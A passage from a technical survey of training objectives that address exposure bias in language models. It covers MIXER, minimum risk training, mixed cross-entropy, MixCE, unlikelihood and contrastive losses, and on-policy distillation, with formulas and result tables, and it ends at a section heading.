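Some recent models do part of their reasoning without writing tokens. In this latent mode, the model feeds a vector computed from its last hidden representation back in as the next input. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, also from October 2026, argue that exposure bias is worse here than in text. A wrong token is still an entry in the vocabulary, so the model has seen its embedding before. A slightly wrong vector may be unlike any input from training, and it affects the next vector in turn, over tens or hundreds of steps. (In text, each token is familiar but the whole prefix may not be, so errors can still accumulate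 there.)

Zou and colleagues' models switch between text and latent reasoning. A small added network, HybridLink, converts the last hidden representation $h$ into the next input:

$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The training data are 54,000 text solutions in which some reasoning steps have a latent label.

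In the first of three supervised fine-tuning stages, the model learns from ordinary text training when to enter and leave latent mode. In the second, the main network stays frozen while HybridLink learns to produce the embeddings of the reference tokens at latent positions. The main network receives only correct embeddings as input during both stages.

The third stage, self-conditioned training, uses two passes like those of Mihaylova and Martins. The first pass reads the gold sequence and records HybridLink's output at each latent position. The second pass uses these vectors in place of the reference embeddings and trains both networks together. Its loss is the likelihood loss at text positions and a term that penalizes distance from the reference embedding at latent positions. The table gives the percentage of competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba,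 solved after each stage.

| Training so far | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| Text format | 20.6 | 19.8 | 62.4 |
| + HybridLink | 23.8 | 22.5 | 73.8 |
| + Self-conditioning | 32.5 | 31.7 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary text fine-tuning, for comparison | 30.8 | 31.7 | 83.8 |

Self-conditioning added about 9 points on each AIME test, compared with about 3 from training HybridLink. On MATH500 the two stages added 10 and 11 points. After self-conditioning, latent reasoning was about as accurate as text reasoning. But the self-conditioning stage is also the first to train the main network and HybridLink together. A control with the same joint training on reference embeddings would show how much of the gain comes from the model's own vectors.

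The two-pass shortcut has the same limit in latent reasoning as in translation. In the first pass, HybridLink computes every vector from a correct prefix, so the second pass contains single-step errors but not the drift that builds up over a long stretch of reasoning.

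## Combining the likelihood loss with other objectives

Scheduled sampling and most of its variants change the training prefix but keep the reference token as the target at every position. Other methods change the loss itself by scoring the model's own whole outputs, adding a second target beside the reference token, or penalizing outputs that the model should avoid. Nearly all of these methods keep the likelihood loss, as one term in a weighted sum or as an earlier stage of training.

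### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues built their method, MIXER, on REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model writes a complete output $\hat{y}$, and a reward function $r$ scores it, for example by its BLEU or ROUGE-2 against the reference. The loss is the negative expected reward:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\left[r(\hat{y})\right]$$

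BLEU counts matching word sequences, so it has no gradient that training could use. REINFORCE needs only the value of the reward, and estimates the gradient from a single sampled output. With respect to the scores $o_t$ that the network computes for position $t$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = \left(r(\hat{y}) - \bar{r}_t\right)\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{1:t-1}, x) - \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_t)\right)$$

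Here $\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_t)$ is a vector with a 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The baseline $\bar{r}_t$ is the reward that a small linear model predicts from the hidden representation at that position.

The second factor is the gradient of the likelihood loss, with the sampled token in place of the reference token. The first factor sets its size and direction. Suppose the model gives "observent" a probability of 0.4 after "Ils" and samples it. If the finished sentence gets a reward of 0.7 and the baseline is 0.5, the update pushes the score of "observent" up with strength $(0.7 - 0.5) \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.12$. A reward of 0.3 would push it down just as strongly.

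This removes two flaws of scheduled sampling. The sampled token serves as its own target, so a missing word no longer misaligns all the later targets. And because the reward depends on the whole output, a token that leads to later errors tends to become less likely. However, all tokens in an output share one reward, so a good word in a bad sentence can lose probability.

Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE by itself to converge in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, an untrained model almost never generates anything that resembles the reference. Nearly every reward is therefore close to zero, as is the baseline, so the model has nothing to learn from. Likelihood training narrows the search. One of their trained language models had a perplexity of 50, compared with about 10,000 for a random one.

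MIXER therefore starts from a likelihood-trained model and hands over the sentence from its end:

1. Train with the likelihood loss alone for several passes through the data.
2. Use the likelihood loss on the first $T - \Delta$ tokens, then let the model write the last $\Delta$ tokens and apply REINFORCE to them. $\Delta$ is usually two or three.
3. After a few more passes, let the model write another two or three tokens, and repeat until it writes the whole output.

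For 15-token sentences and steps of three, the model writes the last 3 tokens, then the last 6, 9, 12 and finally all 15. Its early attempts therefore follow long gold prefixes, where its predictions are most reliable.

MIXER gives each token only one of the two losses. A developer could instead add them in every update, with a weight $\lambda$ on the reward:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{likelihood}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{reward}}$$

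The weight $\lambda$ matters because the two terms can push a word's score in opposite directions. If the reference has "regardent", the likelihood loss pushes "observent" down with strength 0.40, while the reward of 0.7 pushes it up with strength 0.12, so its score rises only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.77. A mixed loss also doesn't remove the need for a good starting point. Ranzato and colleagues found that training from random weights also failed when they combined the two losses without the gradual schedule.

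They tested MIXER with small recurrent networks and greedy decoding. Summarisation here means writing the headline for a news article from its first sentence.

| Task and score | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | End-to-End BackProp | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

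MIXER did best on all three tasks. On two of them, MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods with beam search. But MIXER changes two things at once, training the model on its own prefixes and on the evaluation metric. In translation, scheduled sampling gained 2.4 points without any reward, compared with MIXER's 3.0, so the prefixes may account for most of MIXER's gain. In summarisation, scheduled sampling lowered the score, but the headlines are only about ten words long, so errors have few steps in which to accumulate.

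The choice of reward mattered for headline generation. A model trained with ROUGE-2 as the reward scored 5.80 BLEU, below the 8.16 from likelihood training, while one trained with BLEU as the reward scored 9.32. Part of MIXER's gain therefore comes from fitting a particular metric, so a higher score on that metric is weak evidence that exposure bias has fallen.

### Minimum risk training

REINFORCE learns from one output at a time. Minimum risk training compares several outputs for the same input. Researchers had long used it in older statistical translation systems, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it to neural ones. The risk is the expected cost of the model's output:

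$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\left[c(\hat{y}, y)\right]$$

The cost $c$ is usually the negative BLEU of the candidate $\hat{y}$ against the reference $y$. Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence that has only three possible translations, whose costs are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5.

| Model | Best translation (−1.0) | Worst (−0.3) | Middle (−0.5) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.50 |
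| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.83 |

The risk falls as the model moves probability to the better translations.

A real sentence has far too many possible translations to add up, so the method works with a small set $S$. It puts the reference in the set, samples up to 100 translations from the model, and removes duplicates. It then rescales the probabilities within the set:

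$$Q(\hat{y}) = \frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Training minimises the average cost under $Q$. Each update raises the probability of candidates whose cost is below this average and lowers that of the others, so the average acts as a baseline, as in REINFORCE.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the candidates' weights depend on the model's probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$, the first gets almost all the weight with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value that worked best, their weights are about 51% and 49%. This allows the model to learn from translations to which it assigns very low probability. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply.

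Minimum risk training improved a likelihood-trained recurrent model by 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU on five Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more because its test sets had four reference translations per sentence, or because the languages are less alike. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which method produced each one. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and likelihood training in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%.

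If the candidate set includes the reference, some of the improvement may come from further training on the reference. Wang and Sennrich left the reference out and sampled only four candidates. Their transformer improved from 34.7 to 35.2 BLEU on German–English TED talks.

### Whether the reward matters

With gains this small, it is unclear whether the model learns anything from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by giving every output a reward of 1. A German–English model that started at 30.31 BLEU reached 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward and 30.72 with the constant reward.

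They attribute this to a "peakiness effect", in which training concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely. A constant reward has no effect on average, but it can shift probabilities over a few updates. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8. In 80% of updates, the model samples it and pushes its score up with strength 0.2. In the other 20%, the model samples something else and pushes the token's score down with strength 0.8. These changes cancel over many updates, but a translation model rarely samples from the same prefix more than a few times. After so few samples, the likely token's score has usually risen.

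A sharper next-token distribution can by itself raise BLEU, because sampling then picks fewer unlikely words and the search has a clearer difference in probability between candidates. In the BLEU-reward experiment, the average entropy of this distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

Choshen and colleagues also argue that REINFORCE can make the best token the most probable only if it already ranks close to first. They simulated one prediction over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with initial scores from a real translation model. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, because the model almost never sampled it. In their real translation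 model, the reference token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it was not first.

Another problem with minimum risk training is that it does not maximise the expected reward. Choshen and colleagues prove this with a model that has three possible outputs and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
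| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295. The difference comes from rescaling the probabilities within each small sample. In this example, it reduces the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.560. The proof rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the reduction is large in practice.

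Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In the first, they trained a transformer on German–English TED talks, then applied reinforcement learning on the same talks. In the second, the initial model had been trained on other texts, so the talks were a new domain. The table gives BLEU on TED talks with a beam size of five.

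| Further training | First model trained on TED talks | First model trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on TED references | not applicable | 29.38 |

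Unlike the constant reward, the BLEU reward clearly helped in the new domain. At the usual learning rate, the constant reward made translations worse, and the table's 20.35 is the score of the starting model. At a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward improved the score by 0.09 points.

Peakiness cannot explain this pattern, because the constant reward made the distribution peakier than any other method did and produced no gain. Peakiness may still play some part, since BLEU rose from 22.62 to 23.82 when Kiegeland and Kreutzer made the distribution peakier by sampling at a lower temperature in the new domain.

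The results conflict on whether subtracting a baseline from the reward helps. It stopped Choshen and colleagues' model from learning, but it added almost 2 points in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new domain. In theory it should help, because training can then make poor outputs less likely instead of reinforcing every sampled output to varying degrees.

The two papers are easier to reconcile on the main question. A model that has already learned from a set of references has little to gain from a reward based on those references. Choshen and colleagues worked in that situation, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found gains of about half a point at most there. In a new domain, the reward provides new information, but likelihood training on the new references did better still, so the reward is no substitute for references where they exist.

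Wang and Sennrich's results show the same contrast when the domain changes at test time. On German–Romansh, minimum risk training on legal text did not improve the translation of legal text but added 0.7 BLEU on blogs. The gain on blogs was only 0.1 when the initial model had been trained without label smoothing, so it depends on the starting model. Minimum risk training also increased the advantage of later words in the correct translation over words from a random sentence. Unlike BLEU alone, this is direct evidence that the model uses its prefix differently.

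### The model's own prediction as a second target

The likelihood loss treats every token except the reference as equally wrong. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* relaxes this by adding the model's most probable token, $\hat{y}_t$, as a second target:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[(1-\alpha_i) \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \alpha_i \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\right]$$

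The weight $\alpha_i$ rises linearly from nearly 0 at the first update to 0.5 at the last. If the model's top choice is the reference token, the loss is the ordinary likelihood loss.

Li and Lu, who proposed the method, assume that when a well-trained model gives another token a higher probability than the reference, that token is often a synonym. The training data translate the same source word in different ways, so the model learns to divide its probability among those translations. Suppose it gives "observent" a probability of 0.40 and the reference, "regardent", 0.25. The ordinary loss pushes "regardent" up with strength 0.75 and "observent" down with strength 0.40. With $\alpha_i = 0.5$, the mixed loss pushes both up, "regardent" with strength 0.25 and "observent" with strength 0.10.

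In scheduled sampling, the second target has another purpose, which is to encourage the model to behave the same way after gold and mixed prefixes. The model makes its prediction $\hat{y}_t$ after the gold prefix, then learns to make the same prediction after the mixed prefix. The targets can still be misaligned with the mixed prefix. For example, after the gold prefix "I took a long", the model probably predicts "walk", so both targets would be "walk" even if the mixed prefix is "I took a walk".

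The table shows BLEU for single transformer models with a beam of five.

| Language pair | Teacher forcing | Teacher forcing, mixed loss | Scheduled sampling | Scheduled sampling, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 31.42 | 32.02 | 31.72 | 32.53 |
| Russian–English | 30.24 | 30.74 | 30.63 | 31.23 |
| English–German | 26.91 | 27.28 | 27.29 | 27.57 |

The mixed loss adds 0.3 to 0.8 points, with the smallest gain on English–German, which has the most training data. With teacher forcing, it does about as well as scheduled sampling or slightly better, even though the model never trains on tokens it generated itself. An improvement of this size is therefore not evidence that a method has reduced exposure bias.

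Other tests support the idea that synonyms matter. Li and Lu scored translations of 500 English sentences against ten additional German references, and the mixed loss did better on all ten, by 0.64 points on average. They also found that label smoothing made a model's sampled translations more varied, while the mixed loss made them more alike. The mixed loss therefore concentrates probability on a few candidates instead of spreading it over the vocabulary.

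Li and Lu also tested replacements for the second target on Romanian–English validation data with scheduled sampling. The ordinary loss scored 32.66 and the mixed loss 33.64. Using a completely random token wherever the model's first choice was wrong scored 33.26, so more than half of the gain remained without any synonyms. They suspect that the random targets act as regularisation. Picking at random between the model's two most probable tokens scored 32.17, below the ordinary loss, presumably because it often rewarded the second choice when the first was already right.

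### Forward and reverse KL in one loss

Huszár argued that likelihood-trained models write implausible text because the forward KL divergence penalizes such text too weakly. The forward and reverse divergences can rank models differently. Suppose, for example, that a prompt has two good continuations, each making up 49% of the data, and one garbled continuation making up the other 2%.

| | First good continuation | Second good continuation | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
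|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Model A has the lower forward KL because it covers both good continuations well, even though it writes garbled text ten times as often as such text occurs in the data. Reverse KL is lower for model B, which rarely writes anything bad but gives too little probability to one good continuation.

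Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, combined the two directions. With $P$ for the distribution of human text and $Q$ for the model, their loss is

$$L = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log Q(y)\right] - (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\log P(y)\right]$$

The first term is the usual likelihood loss. The second is the reverse cross-entropy, which is low when the model writes text that is probable under $P$. Unlike reverse KL, it has no term that rewards variety, so minimizing it alone would lead the model to write only the single most probable text. The likelihood term counteracts this.

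Nobody knows $P$ for human text, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the second term. They replace $\log P(y)$ with $P(y)$, which allows them to swap the roles of the two distributions: the average of $P(y)$ over the model's outputs has the same value as the average of $Q(y)$ over human text. The training data are samples of human text, so this average needs neither $P$ nor any sampling from the model. A last and rougher step replaces the probability of the whole text, which is too small to compute with, by separate token probabilities. The result is ordinary likelihood training in which each reference token has the weight

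$$\eta + (1-\eta)\, Q(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a token to which the model assigns probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.91, while one with probability 0.001 has a weight of about 0.10. Training therefore gives less weight to low-probability tokens, which include errors in the data but also rare, correct words.

Zhang and colleagues first tested MixCE on artificial languages in which each word depends only on the one before it, so the true distribution $P$ is known. The best objective was usually a mixture of the two KL divergences. Exact MixCE, which uses $P$ itself, usually came second, and the approximate version was usually somewhat better than likelihood training. For a 1,000-word language based on web text, the average distance from the true distribution was 0.0810 with likelihood training, 0.0744 with exact MixCE and 0.0794 with the approximation, so the approximation achieved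 about a quarter of the exact version's improvement.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on three kinds of English text. Mauve, their main metric, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts and is 1 when the two sets are indistinguishable. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large with plain sampling and with top-p sampling, using the best $p$ for each model.

| Text | Training | Perplexity | Mauve, plain sampling | Mauve, tuned top-p |
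|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Likelihood | 18.24 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia | MixCE | 23.44 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Web pages | Likelihood | 14.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Web pages | MixCE | 14.66 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Stories | Likelihood | 21.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Stories | MixCE | 21.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With plain sampling, MixCE scored higher on Mauve than maximum-likelihood training in every comparison, even where its perplexity was clearly worse. Tuned top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens during generation, removed most of the difference and brought the scores within 0.02 for the two smaller GPT-2 models. Much of MixCE's benefit can therefore also be obtained by changing the decoding rule after training.

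Some of the Mauve gain is also an artefact of length. On Wikipedia text, the MixCE model's passages averaged 89 words, compared with 115 for likelihood training and 125 for human text. When Zhang and colleagues compared fragments of equal length, both models scored 0.93. The human ratings are better evidence because the paired passages had similar lengths. Raters preferred MixCE by 135 judgements to 85 on Wikipedia text and 139 to 79 on web pages, but not on stories, where the count was 111 to 119. The raters saw only plain samples, so their ratings don't show that MixCE beats likelihood training with top-p sampling.

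MixCE never puts the model's own tokens into the training prefix, so it can only make bad tokens rarer, not teach the model to recover from them. This supports Huszár's view that some of the poor text usually blamed on exposure bias comes from the direction of the divergence. However, the fine-tuned models still fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding.

### Penalising bad outputs

A more direct way to discourage bad text is to name it in the loss. Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training for this in 2020. At each position, it takes a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens, such as words that have already appeared in the context, and adds the term

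$$-\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\right)$$

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. This penalty targets repetition more precisely than MixCE does, but the developer must know in advance which tokens are unwanted, and a word that appeared earlier may be the right one to use again.

Contrastive losses avoid such a list by comparing a good example with a bad one. A common form is

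$$\max\{0,\ \rho + S_{\text{bad}} - S_{\text{good}}\}$$

where $S$ is a score, usually a log-probability, and $\rho$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the good example scores higher by at least the margin, so the model stops pushing down bad examples that are already unlikely. In summarisation, Sun and Li used this approach in 2021 with reference summaries as the good examples and the model's own low-quality summaries as the bad ones.

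*Recovery Should Never Deviate from Ground Truth* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to single tokens to correct a possible side effect of scheduled sampling. Training a model to continue correctly after an error can make the erroneous sequence more probable than the reference. Suppose the model's probabilities after "Ils" are 0.30 for the reference token "regardent" and 0.25 for "mangent", and the probability of a full stop is 0.80 after "regardent" and 0.70 after "mangent". The correct sequence is more probable, at 0.24 compared with 0.175. If recovery training raises the 0.70 to 0.98, the wrong sequence becomes more probable, at 0.245, and beam search may choose it.

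Their loss has three parts. The first is the likelihood loss on gold prefixes. The other two apply after a prefix $\tilde{y}$ in which some tokens are wrong:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \max\{0,\ \rho + \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{1:t-1}, x) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{1:t-1}, x)\}$$

$$L_{\text{con}} = \max\{0,\ \rho + \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{1:t-1}, x) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\}$$

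$L_{\text{rec}}$ trains the model to recover by making the reference token $y_t$ more probable than a wrong token $\hat{y}_t$, even after an error. $L_{\text{con}}$ limits that recovery by requiring the reference token to be more probable after the gold prefix than after the wrong one. With $\rho = 0.01$, it adds a loss when the reference token's probability after the error exceeds 99% of its probability after the gold prefix. In the example, the limit is 0.792, so a probability of 0.98 would add a loss of 0.21. He and colleagues give each of these two losses a tenth of the weight of the likelihood loss.

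They compared the method with others by fine-tuning the same likelihood-trained transformers on three language pairs. To measure how often the side effect occurs, they tried the five most probable wrong tokens at each position and counted the cases where a wrong token followed by the next reference token was more probable than the two reference tokens. The last two columns give the average count per position.

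| Method | BLEU, German–English | BLEU, Russian–English | BLEU, English–Russian | Cases, German–English | Cases, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.57 | 30.15 | 15.87 | 0.362 | 0.492 |
| Scheduled sampling | 27.78 | 30.44 | 16.78 | 0.362 | 0.487 |
| Confidence-aware scheduled sampling | 27.86 | 30.59 | 17.10 | 0.366 | 0.504 |
| MIXER | 27.84 | 30.03 | 17.65 | 0.363 | 0.467 |
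| Minimum risk training | 27.41 | 30.39 | 17.15 | 0.353 | 0.479 |
| Three-part loss | 28.10 | 30.59 | 17.35 | 0.354 | 0.486 |

The evidence for the side effect is weak. Standard scheduled sampling didn't increase the number of cases, and the confidence-aware version raised it by only 1% to 2%. Most cases already occur after ordinary likelihood training. Many may also be harmless, because the test counts every token other than the reference as an error. If the model prefers "observent" to "regardent", He and colleagues count this as a failure, while Li and Lu's mixed loss would reward it as a probable synonym.

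The three-part loss matched or beat the other token-level methods, though some of its leads were small. MIXER and minimum risk training no longer showed the large gains reported in 2015, except on English–Russian, where every method helped. They were also much slower. One pass through the data took about 10 hours with MIXER and 14 with minimum risk training on ten GPUs, compared with half an hour for the token-level methods.

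The three-part loss gained 0.9 BLEU on text from other domains for both language pairs tested, nearly twice its gain on news. MIXER did equally well on the out-of-domain German–English text. The larger gain outside news fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that exposure bias does more harm when the text is unfamiliar.

He and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two added parts. On German–English, recovery alone lowered BLEU from 27.57 to 27.23, the limit alone raised it to 27.82, and both together raised it to 28.48. On English–Russian, recovery alone raised BLEU by 0.46 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the 28.48 is almost 0.4 above the method's average over five runs, so the German–English differences could be partly due to chance.

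Their training curves show that the recovery loss fell even when the model trained only on the likelihood loss, which fits the earlier finding that language models learn some self-recovery without special training. In the same run, the limiting loss first fell and then rose, meaning that the model's preference for the gold prefix weakened as it became better at continuing after errors.

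## Learning from a teacher's feedback on the model's own output

Scheduled sampling trains a model on prefixes that contain its own tokens, but cannot supply valid targets for those prefixes. A reward such as BLEU scores the model's actual output, but gives only one number for the whole text. On-policy distillation provides a target at every token of the model's output. The targets come from a teacher, a second and usually larger model that can compute a next-token distribution for any prefix. The teacher has the same role as the expert in DAgger.

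### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Its older, off-policy forms train the student on fixed text, either by ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher's outputs as references or by matching the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position. In both cases the student trains only on prefixes it did not generate, so exposure bias remains.

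Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues changed who writes the text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, call their method generalised knowledge distillation, or GKD. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is at most $\lambda$, the student writes outputs for a batch of prompts. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset.
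2. The student and the teacher each compute a next-token distribution at every prefix of every output.
3. The loss is the divergence between the two distributions, averaged over positions.
4. A gradient step moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's, which stay fixed.

With $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student, the loss on one output of $T$ tokens is

$$D(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\big)$$

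and the objective is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\left[D(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[D(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the share of on-policy data. Setting it to 0 gives off-policy distillation, and setting it to 1 trains the student only on its own outputs. The divergence $D$ can be forward KL, reverse KL or a divergence that interpolates between them.

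The teacher's feedback solves the problem of misaligned targets. In the earlier example, the scheduled-sampling target after the mixed prefix "I took a walk" was a second "walk". A competent teacher puts most of its probability on a full stop or a word such as "in". When $\lambda = 1$, training needs prompts but no reference outputs.

Training on the teacher's distribution also penalizes synonyms less than training on a single reference does. Suppose that after "Ils" the teacher gives "regardent" a probability of 0.50 and "observent" 0.30, while the student gives them 0.25 and 0.40. With forward KL, the gradient with respect to the student's scores is the student's distribution minus the teacher's, so the update pushes "regardent" up with strength 0.25 and "observent" down with strength 0.10. With "regardent" as the single reference, the likelihood loss would have used strengths of 0.75 and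 0.40.

The teacher scores a finished output in one parallel pass, but the student has to generate it token by token. The student must also produce passable text from the start, so Agarwal and colleagues begin with a student already trained by supervised fine-tuning.

### From GKD to current practice

ImitKD, a 2020 forerunner of GKD, corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$ with forward KL. Agarwal and colleagues tested fully on-policy GKD on Google's T5 models, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 to 800 million parameters. Averaged over student sizes, its gains over the starting student were 2.1 times those of older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. These ratios can reflect small absolute differences, since in translation the two smaller students started only 2.4 and 1.0 BLEU below the teacher.

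On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose as the share of student-written solutions increased beyond 25%. In summarisation, on-policy distillation using 5% of the articles and no reference summaries beat both off-policy distillation and ImitKD using the full set. However, the student had already been fine-tuned on reference summaries, so the data saving applies only to the distillation stage. Reverse KL was clearly better for general instruction following, but the choice of divergence hardly mattered for summarisation under greedy decoding.

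GKD does not pass a gradient through the student's sampling. As in scheduled sampling, a token doesn't become less likely because it led to trouble later. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, restored this signal by minimising the reverse KL over complete outputs. Their gradient weights each sampled token mainly by the sum

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \log \frac{p_T(y_{t'} \mid y_{1:t'-1}, x)}{p_S(y_{t'} \mid y_{1:t'-1}, x)}$$

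A token with probability 0.4 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher contributes $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$. That amount also counts against every earlier token in the output, since any of them may have led to this token.

Summing over many random tokens made the training signal noisy and led to two failures. Long outputs tended to have lower sums, so the student learned to write short or even empty answers. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, which scored highly because the teacher assigns high probability to repetition. Gu and colleagues replaced the sum over later tokens with an average and computed the current token's term exactly over the vocabulary. They also drew each token from a mixture with 20% weight on the teacher's distribution. A further loss term on pre-training text helps preserve the student's other abilities.

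Training used about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. The table shows GPT-4's total rating of each model's answers as a percentage of its total rating of the human-written ones.

| Student | Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Matching the teacher on fixed text | Fine-tuning on teacher outputs | MiniLLM | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 760M | GPT-2, 1.5B | 50.7 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
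| OPT, 1.3B | OPT, 13B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT, 6.7B | OPT, 13B | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA, 7B | LLaMA, 13B | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

The gain over the best off-policy method ranges from 1.2 to 8.0 points. On some test sets, students overlapped more with the reference answers than their teachers did. Gu and colleagues suspect that the teachers had exposure bias because they were trained by teacher forcing. Another possibility is that reverse KL concentrates the student on typical answers, which would raise overlap scores on its own.

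Interest in the method grew once reinforcement learning had become a standard way to train reasoning models. The main argument for it is that a teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for a finished output conveys only a few bits of information, however long the output is. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) for this argument. A common current version uses reverse KL on sampled tokens, as MiniLLM does, but weights each token only by its own log-ratio, so, like GKD, it ignores how that token affects later ones.

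### An imitation-learning failure in translation

The quality of the feedback depends on how well the expert, or oracle, handles the student's mistakes. Hormann and Sokolov (2021), in *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles*, found this with an expert that was excellent on correct text. They fine-tuned a German–English translation model with AggreVaTe, a 2014 algorithm related to DAgger. The student translates a sentence, the algorithm picks a random position and a next token, and the expert completes the translation from there. The BLEU the completion adds becomes the training target for the chosen token.

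The oracle used an older statistical translation system, which stores many candidate translations of each sentence in a compact graph. It searched this graph for the continuation with the highest approximate BLEU against the reference. Each continuation took 0.1 to 1 second, which was fast enough for training. When the oracle translated freely or continued a reference prefix, it scored more than 25 BLEU points above the neural model.

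Fine-tuning nevertheless lowered the model's test BLEU slightly, from 34.34 to 34.06 at the best checkpoint and 33.66 by the end. Hormann and Sokolov traced the failure to the prefixes. When they gave the oracle good but imperfect translations to continue, its score dropped by more than 20 BLEU. The graph contained only translations that the old system scored reasonably well, and many of the student's prefixes were missing from it. In those cases the oracle switched to the closest prefix in the graph, so its corrections applied to a sentence the student had not produced.

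### How reliable the teacher is on student prefixes

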